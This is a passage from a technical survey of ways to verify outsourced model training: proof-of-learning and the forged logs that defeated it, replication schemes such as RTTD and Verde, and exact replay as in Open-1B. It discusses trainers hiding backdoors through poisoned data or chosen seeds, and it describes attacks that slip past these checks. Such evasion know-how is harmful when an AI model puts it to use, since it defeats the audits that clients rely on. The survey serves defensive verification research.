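However, the verifier repeats a fraction $Qk/S$ of the training, where $S$ is the number of steps per epoch. With one checkpoint per epoch, $k$ equals $S$, so checking even one segment per epoch means repeating the whole run. With $k = 100$ and $Q = 1$, the verifier repeats about 26% of the training. With $k = 1$ it repeats only 0.26%, but the trainer has to store 78,000 copies of the model. The verifier still sees about 40% of the training examples in that case, by the formula in the 2021 paper, because it checks a different batch in each epoch.

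The test of the starting weights was quite sensitive. On average, weights failed it after seven training steps on the smaller network and one on the larger, when the models were still barely better than guessing. A trainer would therefore find it hard to pass off a partly trained model as an untrained one.

The verifier checks the largest moves first because honest training mostly changes the weights a little at a time, while the forgeries that Jia and colleagues considered contain a sudden jump somewhere. A verifier who checked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding a single jump. In their tests the jump was much larger than any honest step, so checking the largest move in each epoch was enough to find it.

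### The argument that forging costs as much as training

A spoof is a false training record that passes verification. Jia and colleagues add to this definition that the forger must use less computation than honest training would take. They don't count it as a successful attack if a thief repeats all the training, because the thief then gains nothing by stealing the weights.

The main argument for proof-of-learning concerns a thief who has the final weights and tries to reconstruct the log backwards. For each step, the thief needs earlier weights from which an ordinary gradient step leads to the later ones. No formula gives these weights for a deep network, so the thief has to guess and test. Each test requires computing a gradient, as a training step does, so reconstructing 1,000 steps should take at least as much computation as training for 1,000 steps.

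The thief might try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps backwards. Jia and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, going back 50 steps and repeating each experiment 35 times. With larger steps, the replay error soon grew too big to pass. They also went back 50 steps on the two image classifiers, and the resulting weights failed the test for a random start.

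This is reasonable evidence against one kind of forgery. Jia and colleagues say they know of no way to prove it and present it as a conjecture, which covers only numerical methods for running training backwards. The scheme is secure only if every other method that takes less computation than training also fails, including methods that produce an incorrect log the verifier still accepts.

### How the scheme failed

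In the same year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged logs that passed verification. For CIFAR-10, a forged log needed only about 1,000 steps, and forging was faster than honest training for logs of fewer than about 6,000 steps. If forging time is proportional to log length, the shortest forgery took about a sixth as long as training. The same calculation gives about three-eighths for CIFAR-100 and 3% for a ten-category subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Forging was still faster than training when the forger had slower chips than the honest trainer.

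Congyu Fang and the seven researchers who proposed the original scheme later reassessed it in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that the attack by Zhang and colleagues was easy to block. On CIFAR-100, the attack had relied on 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 0.1. The verifier sets both numbers, and the attack stopped working when they were ten times smaller.

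Fang and colleagues then presented forgeries that took less computation and didn't depend on loose settings. The least demanding method forged each segment with no more computation than running the model forwards once. An honest training step takes about three times that, so forging took roughly 0.3% as much computation as training when checkpoints were 100 steps apart, and about 3% when they were 10 steps apart. These logs passed even when the verifier replayed every segment, so checking a larger sample would not have helped.

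The forgery exploited the verifier's error tolerance, $\delta$. The original scheme uses a single $\delta$ for the whole run, but rounding errors vary with the hardware, the software and the stage of training. A $\delta$ large enough for the noisiest honest step is too large for many others, and reducing it causes honest trainers to fail. Fang and colleagues proved that, for any chosen share of honest replays, each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts that share. Nobody knows how to calculate it, because that would require an exact description of the noise on the trainer's machine. Even this tolerance may accept some forgeries, since their errors could fall within the honest range.

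They did find a better rule. Let $g$ be the change in the weights that the trainer recorded for a segment and $g'$ the change that the verifier got. The verifier accepts the segment only if

$$\lVert g-g'\rVert < \alpha\,\min(\lVert g\rVert,\lVert g'\rVert)$$

The tolerance now shrinks when the recorded change is small, and it also limits how far the two changes can differ in direction. With $\alpha = 1$, this rule stopped all the attacks known at the time. The rule is still loose, since two changes can pass while pointing almost 60 degrees apart. Fang and colleagues don't claim that it is optimal, and they leave open whether an attacker could get past an optimal rule.

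The rule of checking the largest moves failed because a forger can predict which segments will be checked. A forger who knew that the verifier checked five segments per epoch could always make sure those five were sound and the false ones went unchecked. The 2021 paper had warned of this and suggested adding random checks. Fang and colleagues object more generally that a sample certifies a run only if errors elsewhere would show up in the sample, and choosing the largest moves doesn't guarantee that.

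The conjecture about working backwards has held up better. The successful forgeries all contained false steps, and Fang and colleagues tried several times to construct a log of genuine steps that ended at a stolen model's weights, but failed. They believe no computationally efficient method currently exists for deep networks, but they could not prove it because that would require answering open questions about how training converges. They conclude that nobody can currently prove proof-of-learning secure, and they recommend relying more on cryptography, such as commitments to the training data.

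### Later repairs

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that the flaw in schemes based on replay "has not been fixed yet". They also broke a newer scheme that checks only statistical properties of the checkpoints. A forged log gave the same result as a genuine one on five of the scheme's six measures, and appeared more genuine on the sixth.

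The paper's own method doesn't require the verifier to replay the training or see the training data. Instead, the verifier searches for a small artificial dataset that would move the weights along roughly the path in the log. It then trains new models on this dataset and measures their accuracy on real test data. Real examples shaped the path in an honest log, so a dataset recovered from it should produce more accurate models than one recovered from a forged log.

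Chang and colleagues compared honest logs with seven forgeries on three kinds of network, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the largest artificial datasets they tried, the honest log was always the most accurate, at 1.07 to 1.41 times the accuracy of the best forgery. With smaller ones, a forgery beat the honest log in every CIFAR-10 test. The method also works by choosing the best of several competing claims to the same model, but a client with one trainer has only one log.

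Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, try to make cheating unprofitable instead of impossible. The protocol assigns the random seed, and the trainer commits to a fingerprint of every checkpoint before the verifier reveals a secret random choice of segments to replay. The trainer therefore can't predict which segments will be replayed. The protocol also removes most of the tolerance for differences between the logged and replayed weights, because the verifier expects them to match.

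Suppose the trainer does a share $\rho$ of the work honestly and has no competitors for the job. Its expected profit is

$$u(\rho) = \bigl[q(\rho)-\gamma\,(1-q(\rho))\bigr]R-\rho M$$

where $R$ is the payment, $M$ the cost of doing all the training, $q(\rho)$ the chance of passing the checks and $\gamma R$ the fine for failing. The scheme aims to make this profit highest at $\rho = 1$. For example, suppose the payment is 120, the training costs 100 and there is no fine, so an honest trainer earns 20. A trainer who skips a tenth of the segments saves 10 but has only about an 81% chance of passing two random checks. Its expected profit falls to about 7.

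Few checks are needed, so Zhao, Chen and colleagues put the extra computation at no more than a tenth of the computation used for training. But the formula leaves out anything the trainer gains from a backdoor. If a saboteur does all the work and corrupts one segment out of 200, two checks miss it 99% of the time, and the saboteur's expected profit falls only from 20 to 18.80, a loss many saboteurs would accept. Zhao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and discuss possible additions for attackers who aren't trying to save money.

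If the checks deter all cheating, a paid auditor can save money by approving every log without checking it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can make honesty stable for both the trainer and the auditor if checking costs money and the auditor reports only success or failure. In their solution, the trainer plants harmless deviations in the run, and the auditor earns a reward for finding them. A client that does its own checking doesn't have this problem.

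Different types of GPU still round differently when the seed is assigned. Zhao, Chen and colleagues suggest using high precision and a tolerance too small for any meaningful attack, which reduces the original problem but does not remove it. Exact replay, as achieved for OPEN-1B, would remove it.

In *PoLO*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also object to schemes that require an exact match, because an honest log can fail them. They instead put watermarks, hidden patterns that the owner can later detect, into the weights throughout training. Each watermark depends on a fingerprint of the previous stage, so the watermarks form a chain. The verifier looks for the watermarks instead of repeating any training, which keeps the data private and takes 1.5% to 10% of the computation of earlier methods. In their tests, forging a chain took 1.1 to 4 times the resources of making an honest one. In *SecurePoL*,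 Ural and Yoshigoe (2025) combine watermarks with a training log and require both to be consistent.

If forging a training log takes 1.1 times as much computation as honest training, that may well deter a thief, who could train a model with less, but it would not deter a saboteur who was going to do the training anyway. Deng and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that aim to destroy a model's value, and their check does not establish which examples the trainer used.

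### What a valid log says about a backdoor

A trainer who plants a backdoor by poisoning the data can do all the training it was paid for and log every step truthfully. The verifier's replays will match, even with better tolerances and sampling, because the logged steps did produce those weights. By the definition in the 2021 paper, this isn't a spoof, since the trainer has saved no computation.

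The log is more useful when the client supplied the data, because the client can compare the logged examples with its own and notice any it never approved. To hide a poisoned example, the trainer would have to log the wrong data for that step. The verifier would catch this only by replaying that segment and finding a difference larger than the tolerance. The experiments by Jia et al. and Fang et al. tested false claims of ownership rather than backdoors, so they don't show how often replay would catch a hidden poisoned example. Different data can sometimes produce the same training step, which weakens the log as evidence of what data the trainer used.

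A valid log would not expose the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in the random numbers either, because the test of the starting weights can't detect it. The remedy is again to keep the trainer from choosing the seed, which the scheme of Zhao, Chen and colleagues already does for a different reason.

If the trainer also chose the data, a passed check shows only that the replayed segments follow the trainer's own recipe, within the tolerance. The client must trust whoever vetted the data and also the verifier, who sees the checkpoints and much of the training set. The published tests of replay used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards, and a log for a large language model would need far more storage.

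The log may be most useful after something has gone wrong. By signing the fingerprints in it, the trainer commits to specific examples in a specific order, and Fang and colleagues note that it cannot later deny having used them. A client who discovers a backdoor months after delivery would at least know which data to examine, if the log was truthful and someone kept the data.

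## Replicated training: comparing several providers

A training log comes from the party that the client distrusts. The client can get independent evidence by paying other providers to repeat some or all of the work, then comparing their results with the trainer's. This is useful only if at least one provider is honest, and some methods need more than one honest provider.

### Comparing updates from several clouds

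In 2025, a team led by Jia, who also led the original proof-of-learning paper, designed a way for clients with little computing power to compare several providers, called Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD). They assume the trainer may ignore the client's specification, use any amount of poisoned data, and change the training algorithm.

The client hires one provider as the primary server and gives it the job in sub-runs of $k$ steps, collecting the weights after each. For $m$ of these sub-runs, chosen at random, it also sends the starting weights and instructions to $n-1$ other providers. Honest results still differ slightly, because each server uses its own random seed. A backdoored result should differ more, because the malicious server has trained the model for a second task as well. With 16 servers, at least eight of them honest, the comparison works as follows:

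1. The client measures the distance between every pair of returned models, which gives 120 distances.
2. It finds the 28 distances that are closest to each other. Eight honest servers form 28 pairs, so this group should contain the honest pairs.
3. It looks for seven distances between the primary server and the others that could plausibly belong to this group, using a standard statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov, at a significance level of 0.01). If it finds none, it flags the primary server as malicious.

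The difference between two models' weights is a poor measure of distance here, because a malicious server can lower its learning rate to keep its weights close to the honest ones. Jia and colleagues therefore use Zest, which compares the models' behaviour. It hides parts of some sample images, records how each model's answers change, and compares these changes between models.

### What RTTD detects

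The main tests used two image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for photographs of traffic signs. Eight servers were honest and eight planted backdoors of different kinds. Over 15 runs with various settings, RTTD caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly accused one of 120 honest ones. The 120 attacks were not independent, because the runs reused the same kinds of backdoor. RTTD also classified all five servers correctly in a small test with BERT, a language model that Jia and colleagues fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic.

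RTTD is less accurate at the start of training, at only 74%, because honest results vary more then. Jia and colleagues consider this a minor weakness for two reasons. Early backdoors tend to fade, which they confirmed on CIFAR-10, and reinforcing one later gives the client another chance to catch it.

A second limitation is that the comparison won't reveal a lasting backdoor that the trainer planted in an earlier sub-run nobody repeated. When the starting weights already contained a backdoor, RTTD correctly cleared the servers that continued the training honestly, so a passed check covers only the repeated sub-run.

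The extra training amounts to $m \cdot k \cdot (n-1)$ steps, plus a smaller amount of computation to measure distances. The statistical test needed about six honest servers to exceed 95% accuracy, so a client might hire eight providers and hope that no more than two are malicious. The CIFAR-10 example has 45 sub-runs. Repeating five of them on seven other servers adds 35 sub-runs, or 78% of the original training, and any given corrupted sub-run has an 11% chance of being among the five. Repeating all 45 would add seven times the original training. Jia and colleagues also got good results with three to five providers, but they had to change the test or send each provider the same job several times.

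They tried and failed to defeat RTTD by training backdoored models to imitate honest ones on the images that Zest uses. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, later had more success against an RTTD-style check on Qwen3-4B, a language model. One malicious server altered its training updates as much as it could without standing out from six honest servers, and changed 64% of the predictions it targeted. Su and colleagues had chosen predictions on which the model was nearly undecided, so this was easier than planting a general backdoor. Still, the result suggests that RTTD is not yet reliable for language models. Jia and colleagues say that Zest works only for classifiers and that they know of no suitable distance measure for models that generate text.

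### Finding the first disagreement

Honest providers don't always produce identical weights, so RTTD has to judge how much difference is suspicious. If their weights were always identical, any difference would prove that some provider had departed from the specification, and the client would only need to find out which one.

*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) showed how a client with little computing power can do this. Teutsch and Reitwießner independently developed a similar method in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) and built it into TrueBit, a system for checking large computations on a shared public ledger.

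Suppose two providers start with the same weights and finish 1,024 steps later with different ones. Each has committed to a fingerprint of its weights after every step. A referee, who may be the client, first compares the fingerprints at step 512. If they differ, the referee searches the first half, and if they match, the second half. Each comparison halves the stretch in dispute, so after ten comparisons the referee has found a single step where the providers agree about the weights before it and disagree about the weights after it. The referee then computes that step to see which provider was wrong.

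A run of about a million steps needs only 20 halvings, so the referee does very little work. But the second provider has repeated the entire run, which is why this method can expose a trainer who corrupts a single step that a spot check would probably miss.

### An auditor with different hardware

The halving search fails if honest runs differ, because the referee would then find a disagreement even though nobody cheated. Srivastava and colleagues solve this for an auditor whose GPU is a different type from the trainer's. The trainer and auditor both compute with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's result to 32 bits. The differences between GPUs mostly affect the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them.

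Rounding doesn't remove the differences between the trainer's and auditor's results when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. With whole numbers, for example, the trainer might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while the auditor gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. If the trainer's value is very close to a whole number, the trainer records "ignore" instead. Without this exception, a trainer who got 2.0001 would record "down", and an auditor who got 1.9999 would round down to 1.

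Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on two models. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. In both cases, every pairing of the three GPU types produced identical weights. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

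The main drawback is storage. After compression, the rounding records took up 91 to 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 for GPT-2. The whole ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would need more than 7 terabytes. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 roundings per step, so almost all of this data is unnecessary, but nobody can yet predict which roundings will need correcting.

The records also give a dishonest trainer some influence over the final model. A trainer that knows which GPU the auditor uses can find values so close to a rounding boundary that the auditor would accept either rounding. With $n$ such values, it can choose among up to $2^n$ final models. These all come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer can't insert a backdoor of its own design this way. Srivastava and colleagues leave open what a trainer could achieve by choosing carefully.

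### Verde's search for one wrong operation

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the dispute method to large neural networks in *Verde*. Most of them work at Gensyn, which wants to build a market for computing power from untrusted providers. In Verde, the client sends the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if their results all match. If the results differ, the providers answer a referee's questions until the dispute comes down to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication.

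Verde narrows the dispute faster than halving does. Fingerprinting a model with 8 billion weights takes about 15 seconds, so doing it after every step would slow training considerably. Instead, the providers save only $N$ checkpoints during the run. When a dispute begins, each sends all $N$ fingerprints at once, and the referee finds the first interval in which they diverge. Both providers then repeat that interval, saving $N$ new checkpoints within it. With $N = 32$, two rounds are enough to find the first differing step in a run of 1,024 steps, because 32 × 32 = 1,024.

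A larger $N$ reduces the work needed to resolve a dispute but requires more storage. With $N = 20$, each provider repeats less than 6% of the run and stores a few hundred gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. With $N = 100$, each provider repeats about 1% but stores several terabytes.

Once the referee has found the disputed step, the providers send fingerprints of every operation in it, including its inputs and outputs. The referee looks at the first operation on which they differ:

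- If the providers performed different operations, the client's specification shows which was right.
- If they used different inputs, the referee checks those inputs against fingerprints on which both providers had already agreed.
- If they used the same inputs but got different outputs, the referee repeats the operation.

Only the last case requires the referee to do any of the model's arithmetic, and a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

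Honest providers can get exactly matching results because they all use RepOps, a library that makes different GPUs do additions in the same order. Arun and colleagues estimate the total cost, including the second run, at less than ten times that of ordinary training. Their published benchmarks test the library on models with up to 8 billion weights but don't measure how long it takes to settle a complete dispute. The library works with one GPU per provider, whereas large training runs use many.

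### What one honest provider guarantees

Verde guarantees that the client gets the correct result if at least one provider follows the specification. It assumes an honest referee and fingerprints that nobody can forge, but it doesn't need an honest majority. Nine colluding providers can't outvote one honest provider, because the referee checks the disputed operation itself. RTTD offers less protection against collusion. It caught a malicious provider that returned the same backdoored model for five of 15 jobs, but Jia and colleagues warn of many errors if colluding servers match or outnumber honest ones.

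If all the providers are dishonest and return different results, Verde's referee will reject all but one of the results. The client then accepts a wrong result with no evidence against the provider that produced it. If the providers all return the same wrong result, there is no dispute for the referee to resolve.

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proposes contracts meant to make collusion unprofitable for two clouds doing the same job. Each cloud pays a deposit, and one that cheats alone forfeits it to the honest cloud. The clouds could respond with a secret contract of their own that punishes betrayal, so the client also offers immunity and a reward to the first cloud that reports the collusion, even if that cloud goes along with it. Dong and colleagues proved that two rational clouds would then both choose to be honest, under certain assumptions about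 the payments. Running each contract cost less than a dollar.

Like other financial incentives, this may not deter a saboteur who values the backdoor more than the deposit and the reward. The scheme also requires two clouds with separate interests. Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that an attacker on an open network can pose as any number of participants. A client who hires established companies has less to fear from this, but should still find out who owns them and whose machines they rent.

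Providers can also fail together without colluding. Arun and colleagues give the example of providers that share a data centre, where an intruder could corrupt their runs in the same way, so that the results match and no dispute arises. Shared software creates a similar risk. If an attacker has tampered with a library that all the providers use, they may all return the same backdoored weights. Exact comparison makes this risk harder to avoid because all the providers have to perform the arithmetic in the same order.

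Even independent, honest providers don't help if the specification is harmful, because they will all train on the same poisoned examples and produce the same backdoor.

A trainer can also hide a backdoor in the random numbers used for training. In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer gives the auditor the randomness it used, so the audit would approve such a backdoor unless the client had chosen the seed. In Verde, the client supplies the starting weights, which removes one opportunity for this tampering, but other random choices in the run still need a seed that the trainer didn't pick.

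### Who pays, and what happens if nobody checks

The client pays for the repeated work in RTTD and Verde, whether or not anyone cheats. Dong and colleagues argue that clients can afford two runs but not three. They estimated in 2017 that typical companies saved 50% to 69% by moving computing from their own machines to Amazon's cloud. On those figures, two runs would cost 62% to 100% of doing the work in-house, and three would cost 93% to 150%. These estimates are for general computing, and a client without GPUs may have no in-house option.

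The alternative, called an optimistic method, is to accept the trainer's result by default and repeat the run only if someone challenges it. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) uses such a method to check the outputs of models that are already trained. Anyone may challenge a result during a fixed period, after which it becomes final. One honest checker is enough to stop a false result, but a false result that nobody checks will become final too.

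In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, the client calls in an auditor when it suspects foul play. This is a weak point against backdoors, because a well-hidden one gives no cause for suspicion. The client would have to order audits routinely or at random, and before relying on the model, since an audit after an attack can only establish who was responsible.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues found that a paid auditor saves money by approving everything when cheating is rare. Paying outsiders to watch for errors creates the same problem, which *It Takes Two* (2024) states as a theorem for one or more checkers.

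Teutsch and Reitwießner think it is unrealistic to rely on one honest volunteer in a large public system, so their system, TrueBit, occasionally forces providers to submit a wrong answer and pays a large prize to whoever finds it. In an actual dispute, the loser pays, whether that is a provider that cheated or a challenger that raised a false alarm.

A client with a single important model can avoid these incentives by ordering the second run itself and comparing the fingerprints. To prevent the second provider from copying the first provider's answer instead of doing the work, the client should keep both results secret until each provider has committed to its own.

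### Accepting small differences to save money

Exact comparison restricts how providers do their arithmetic. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) contrasts it with *TAO* (2025), which settles disputes about the outputs of trained models by allowing each type of operation a measured amount of rounding error. OVIG, by Su and colleagues, applies a similar tolerance when checking training. They first repeat a short honest run on different GPUs to measure how much the gradients normally differ. After the real run, a committee replays randomly chosen intervals and rejects any whose gradients differ from the replay by more than about three times the largest differences measured in the short run.

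OVIG caught every tested attack in the intervals that the committee replayed, across language, image and image-generation models. It also withstood the attack that had succeeded against the RTTD-style check. In a simulated million-step fine-tuning run on part of Qwen3-4B, a five-member committee that replayed 5% of the intervals added 14.3% to the computation, excluding the initial measurements.

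In exchange for the saving, OVIG gives weaker guarantees than Verde. It needs an honest majority on the committee, and if a trainer corrupts one interval, the committee has only a 5% chance of replaying it. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit to deter such a trainer. By their formula, with a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the deposit must be about 21 times the backdoor's value to the trainer, minus the payment for the job. A backdoor worth $1 million would require a deposit of roughly $21 million, but the deposit they calculate for their example run is $493.

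## Open-1B: a training run that anyone can repeat bit for bit

Verde's exact comparison depends on RepOps, a library that makes different chips round in the same way. The version that Arun and colleagues described worked with one GPU per provider. In September 2026 Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that it had trained on 48 GPUs. An outsider can repeat any step of the run on a single computer and check that every bit matches.

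Gensyn published the final weights, the full dataset, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps, a fingerprint (hash) of the state at every step, and a program for auditing steps. *OPEN-1B*, its report on the run, calls such a model "fully auditable". Open-source models such as OLMo don't meet this standard, because rounding differences prevent outsiders from reproducing their weights exactly.

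### What has to match

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. Most machine-learning software has a setting for this. Reproducibility also requires the same result on different hardware, such as an NVIDIA GPU and a laptop's processor. An auditor who doesn't own the trainer's type of machine needs reproducibility.

The best-known obstacle to repeating a run bit for bit is the order of addition. RepOps computes every sum in one fixed order on all hardware, even when another order would be faster on a particular chip.

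Chips also differ in how they compute $a \times b + c$. They can round once at the end, which is called a fused multiply-add, or round the product first and then the sum. In a format that keeps three digits, 1.11 × 1.11 + 0.004 comes to 1.24 with one rounding and 1.23 with two. The compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, usually determines which method is used. The method may vary between chips, so RepOps always rounds twice.

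Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. RepOps makes all three use zero. Averages can also differ in their last digits, because an ordinary processor divides by the number of items while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by the reciprocal. Gensyn's software always multiplies by the same precomputed reciprocal.

Random numbers are a bigger problem, because the same seed produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Most generators keep an internal state that changes with every draw. RepOps instead calculates the number at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$, so the result doesn't depend on the chip or how it divides the work.

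Open-1B also helps guard against backdoors hidden in the random numbers, which can remain even when a replay matches exactly. All its randomness comes from a single published seed, 42, so an auditor can recompute the starting weights. Gensyn chose the seed itself, but programmers use 42 so often by convention that Gensyn is unlikely to have found it by searching for a harmful seed.

The auditor must also train on the same examples in the same order. Ordinary data-loading software changes the order when the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn defined one long sequence of text that depends only on the seed and the list of data files. The program joins documents end to end and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, enough for 4,096 predictions of the next token. With $R$ GPUs, numbered from 0, GPU $r$ takes window $m$ if

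$$m \bmod R = r$$

Changing the number of GPUs therefore changes which chip processes a window, but not what each batch contains.

Finally, the GPUs must add their gradients together at every step. Standard software chooses the order of addition according to how the GPUs are connected, so a single computer adding the same numbers gets an answer that differs by about one part in 100 billion. This difference is far too small to affect the model's quality, but it changes the hash. Gensyn wrote replacements in which each machine adds its eight GPUs' gradients in numerical order, and the machines then combine their totals in a fixed pattern of pairs.

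### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to check step 50,001:

1. The auditor downloads the checkpoint for step 50,000.
2. The audit program rebuilds the batch of 1,152 windows and divides it into 48 shares, one for each GPU in the original cluster.
3. The auditor's computer works through the shares one after another, adding up the gradients in the order that the cluster used.
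4. It updates the weights according to the published recipe.
5. It hashes the result and compares this with the hash that Gensyn published for step 50,001.

If the hashes match and the audit software is sound, the step followed the published recipe on the published data. Unlike proof-of-learning, this check has no tolerance that a forger could exploit, so it works against a saboteur as well as a trainer trying to save money.

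The audit program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. In Gensyn's tests, a machine with eight H100 GPUs processed about 42,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and about 2.4 years to repeat the whole run, and consumer hardware would take longer.

An auditor who wants to check step 50,050 also has to replay the 49 steps before it, because nobody can turn a hash back into weights. It therefore makes sense to check all 100 steps between two checkpoints together. For most of the run, checking one such interval would take one H100 about a day. The run has 810 intervals, including a shorter one at the end.

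### Collective verification

Gensyn wants to spread this work among many independent auditors, as different people check different parts of an open-source program. Each auditor certifies some steps, and the hashes show that one auditor's final state is the next auditor's starting state. Once auditors have certified every step, the certificates form a chain from the starting weights to the finished model.

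Until then, the audits amount to a spot check, which could easily miss a single bad step.

The certificates are also only as reliable as the people who issue them. If an auditor reports a mismatch, anyone can confirm it by repeating the step. A report that everything matched is harder to rely on, because confirming it takes as much computation as the original audit.

*OPEN-1B* gives no count of audited steps, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. The only checks it reports are Gensyn's own. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each restarted from an earlier checkpoint, and Gensyn compared hashes for the steps it had to repeat. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *CertiSum* that Gensyn reports no replay on a different number of devices, although an outside audit on one computer would be such a replay. The design may well work as described, but so far the published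 evidence comes from Gensyn repeating its own steps.

### What exact replay cost

Gensyn compared its software with a well-optimised version of the same model in PyTorch, the standard software for training. The table shows how many tokens each version processed per second.

| Version | One machine (8 GPUs) | Six machines (48 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
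| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, hashing every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

With 16-bit numbers, RepOps was about 12 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. Gensyn therefore used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications, which reduced the slowdown to 6.8 times on one machine and 5.2 times on six. The slowdown was smaller on six machines partly because the slow network between them delayed PyTorch more than RepOps, so it might be larger on a cluster with a faster network.

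Gensyn says training took about five times as long as with optimised PyTorch, but this leaves out the hashing, which added about six seconds to every step. With hashing, as in the released run, training on six machines took about 6.7 times as long. The company expects to remove nearly all of the time that hashing adds by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

Using 8-bit numbers also affected training. Gensyn trained the same design on the same data in 16-bit PyTorch, and after 400 billion tokens the two versions' training losses were about 0.2 apart, which means the probabilities they typically gave to the correct next token differed by roughly 20%. Early attempts with 8-bit numbers were also unstable. The usual remedy is to round up or down at random, but that would have required adding reproducible random numbers to the optimizer, so Gensyn found a different fix.

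The released run took 27.8 days of computing and covered 400 billion tokens, a tenth of the 4 trillion used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Gensyn says it used fewer tokens because the software was slower and the company's resources were limited. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on Gensyn's set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. It scored lower on everyday reasoning (48.6 against 67.5) and trivia (30.0 against 50.1), but higher on difficult school science questions (36.2 against 26.1). These results don't separate the effect of 8-bit numbers from that of less training data. A client would have to decide whether being able to audit the model is worth paying several times as much or accepting a weaker one.

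### Cheaper ways to get an exact match

Gensyn makes the trainer use slower arithmetic so that the auditor can match it. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, instead let the trainer use the GPU's normal matrix multiplication and reproduce its results on an ordinary processor. They give a small example of why this is difficult. The exact answer to

$$65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001 - 65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001$$

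is 0.002. One type of NVIDIA GPU gives 0.0020 and another gives 0, and NVIDIA doesn't publish all the details that would explain the difference.

They therefore worked out each chip's rules by experiment. To find the order of addition, for example, they gave some of the numbers large values that cancelled each other out. If these had no effect on the final result, the chip must have added that group separately before combining it with the rest. Other tests revealed how the chip rounds, how many digits it keeps internally and how it treats numbers close to zero. A simulator built on these rules exactly matched the results of multiplying 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on three generations of NVIDIA GPU.

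The trainer's GPU code stays the same, and the auditor only needs to know which type of GPU the trainer used. However, matrix multiplication is only part of a training step. Rhyner and colleagues point out that reproducing one GPU's arithmetic elsewhere does not remove the differences caused by splitting the work among a different number of GPUs.

Their own system, CertiSum, avoids the problem of order in another way. Order matters only if the computer has to round along the way. In a format with three digits, 12 + 4 + 4 gives 20 in any order, because no partial sum needs a fourth digit. CertiSum is for training with 4-bit numbers, which are so coarse that their products often add up without any rounding. For two lists of numbers $a_k$ and $b_k$, written as whole multiples of a common unit, the GPU's 32-bit result is exact in any order if

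$$\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}$$

and the numbers stay within the range the format can represent. The limit is about 16.8 million.

Calculating this sum for every result would mean doing the multiplication again, so CertiSum first tries quicker estimates, such as multiplying the total size of the numbers in one list by the largest number in the other. If the first list totals 5,000 and the largest number in the second is 100, the sum can't exceed 500,000, and the fast result is safe. When none of the estimates is low enough, CertiSum recomputes the result exactly by a slower method. It also uses exact methods from the start for the 46% to 68% of a training step's matrix arithmetic where the estimates would rarely succeed.

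Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 8 billion weights, for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. The losses matched exactly at every step, as did the final weights and optimizer states. With the vendors' ordinary software, the losses differed from the first step, by as much as 20% on one dataset. In another test of CertiSum on AMD GPUs, changing the number of GPUs and the division of work during the run did not change the results.

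In tests on three models, CertiSum made training steps 12% to 61% slower than inexact 4-bit training with larger inputs, and 15% to 77% slower with smaller ones. Open-1B's slowdown was much larger, though it was measured against a different baseline. The CertiSum tests were also far smaller, with at most four GPUs and 200 steps in the main comparison, while Open-1B's run used 48 GPUs and took 80,957 steps.

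Large developers already have reasons to make training deterministic, which is part of making it repeatable bit for bit. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-V4, a model far larger than Open-1B. DeepSeek's replacement for NVIDIA's matrix multiplication is reportedly at least as fast as a standard method in most cases. Determinism could help an auditor who has the same hardware and software, but it doesn't let an auditor use different hardware.

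### Whether the final hash settles how the model was trained

Gensyn claims that the run's final hash "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". A hash by itself is only a commitment, so the claim depends on auditors having replayed the steps behind it and on the software they used.

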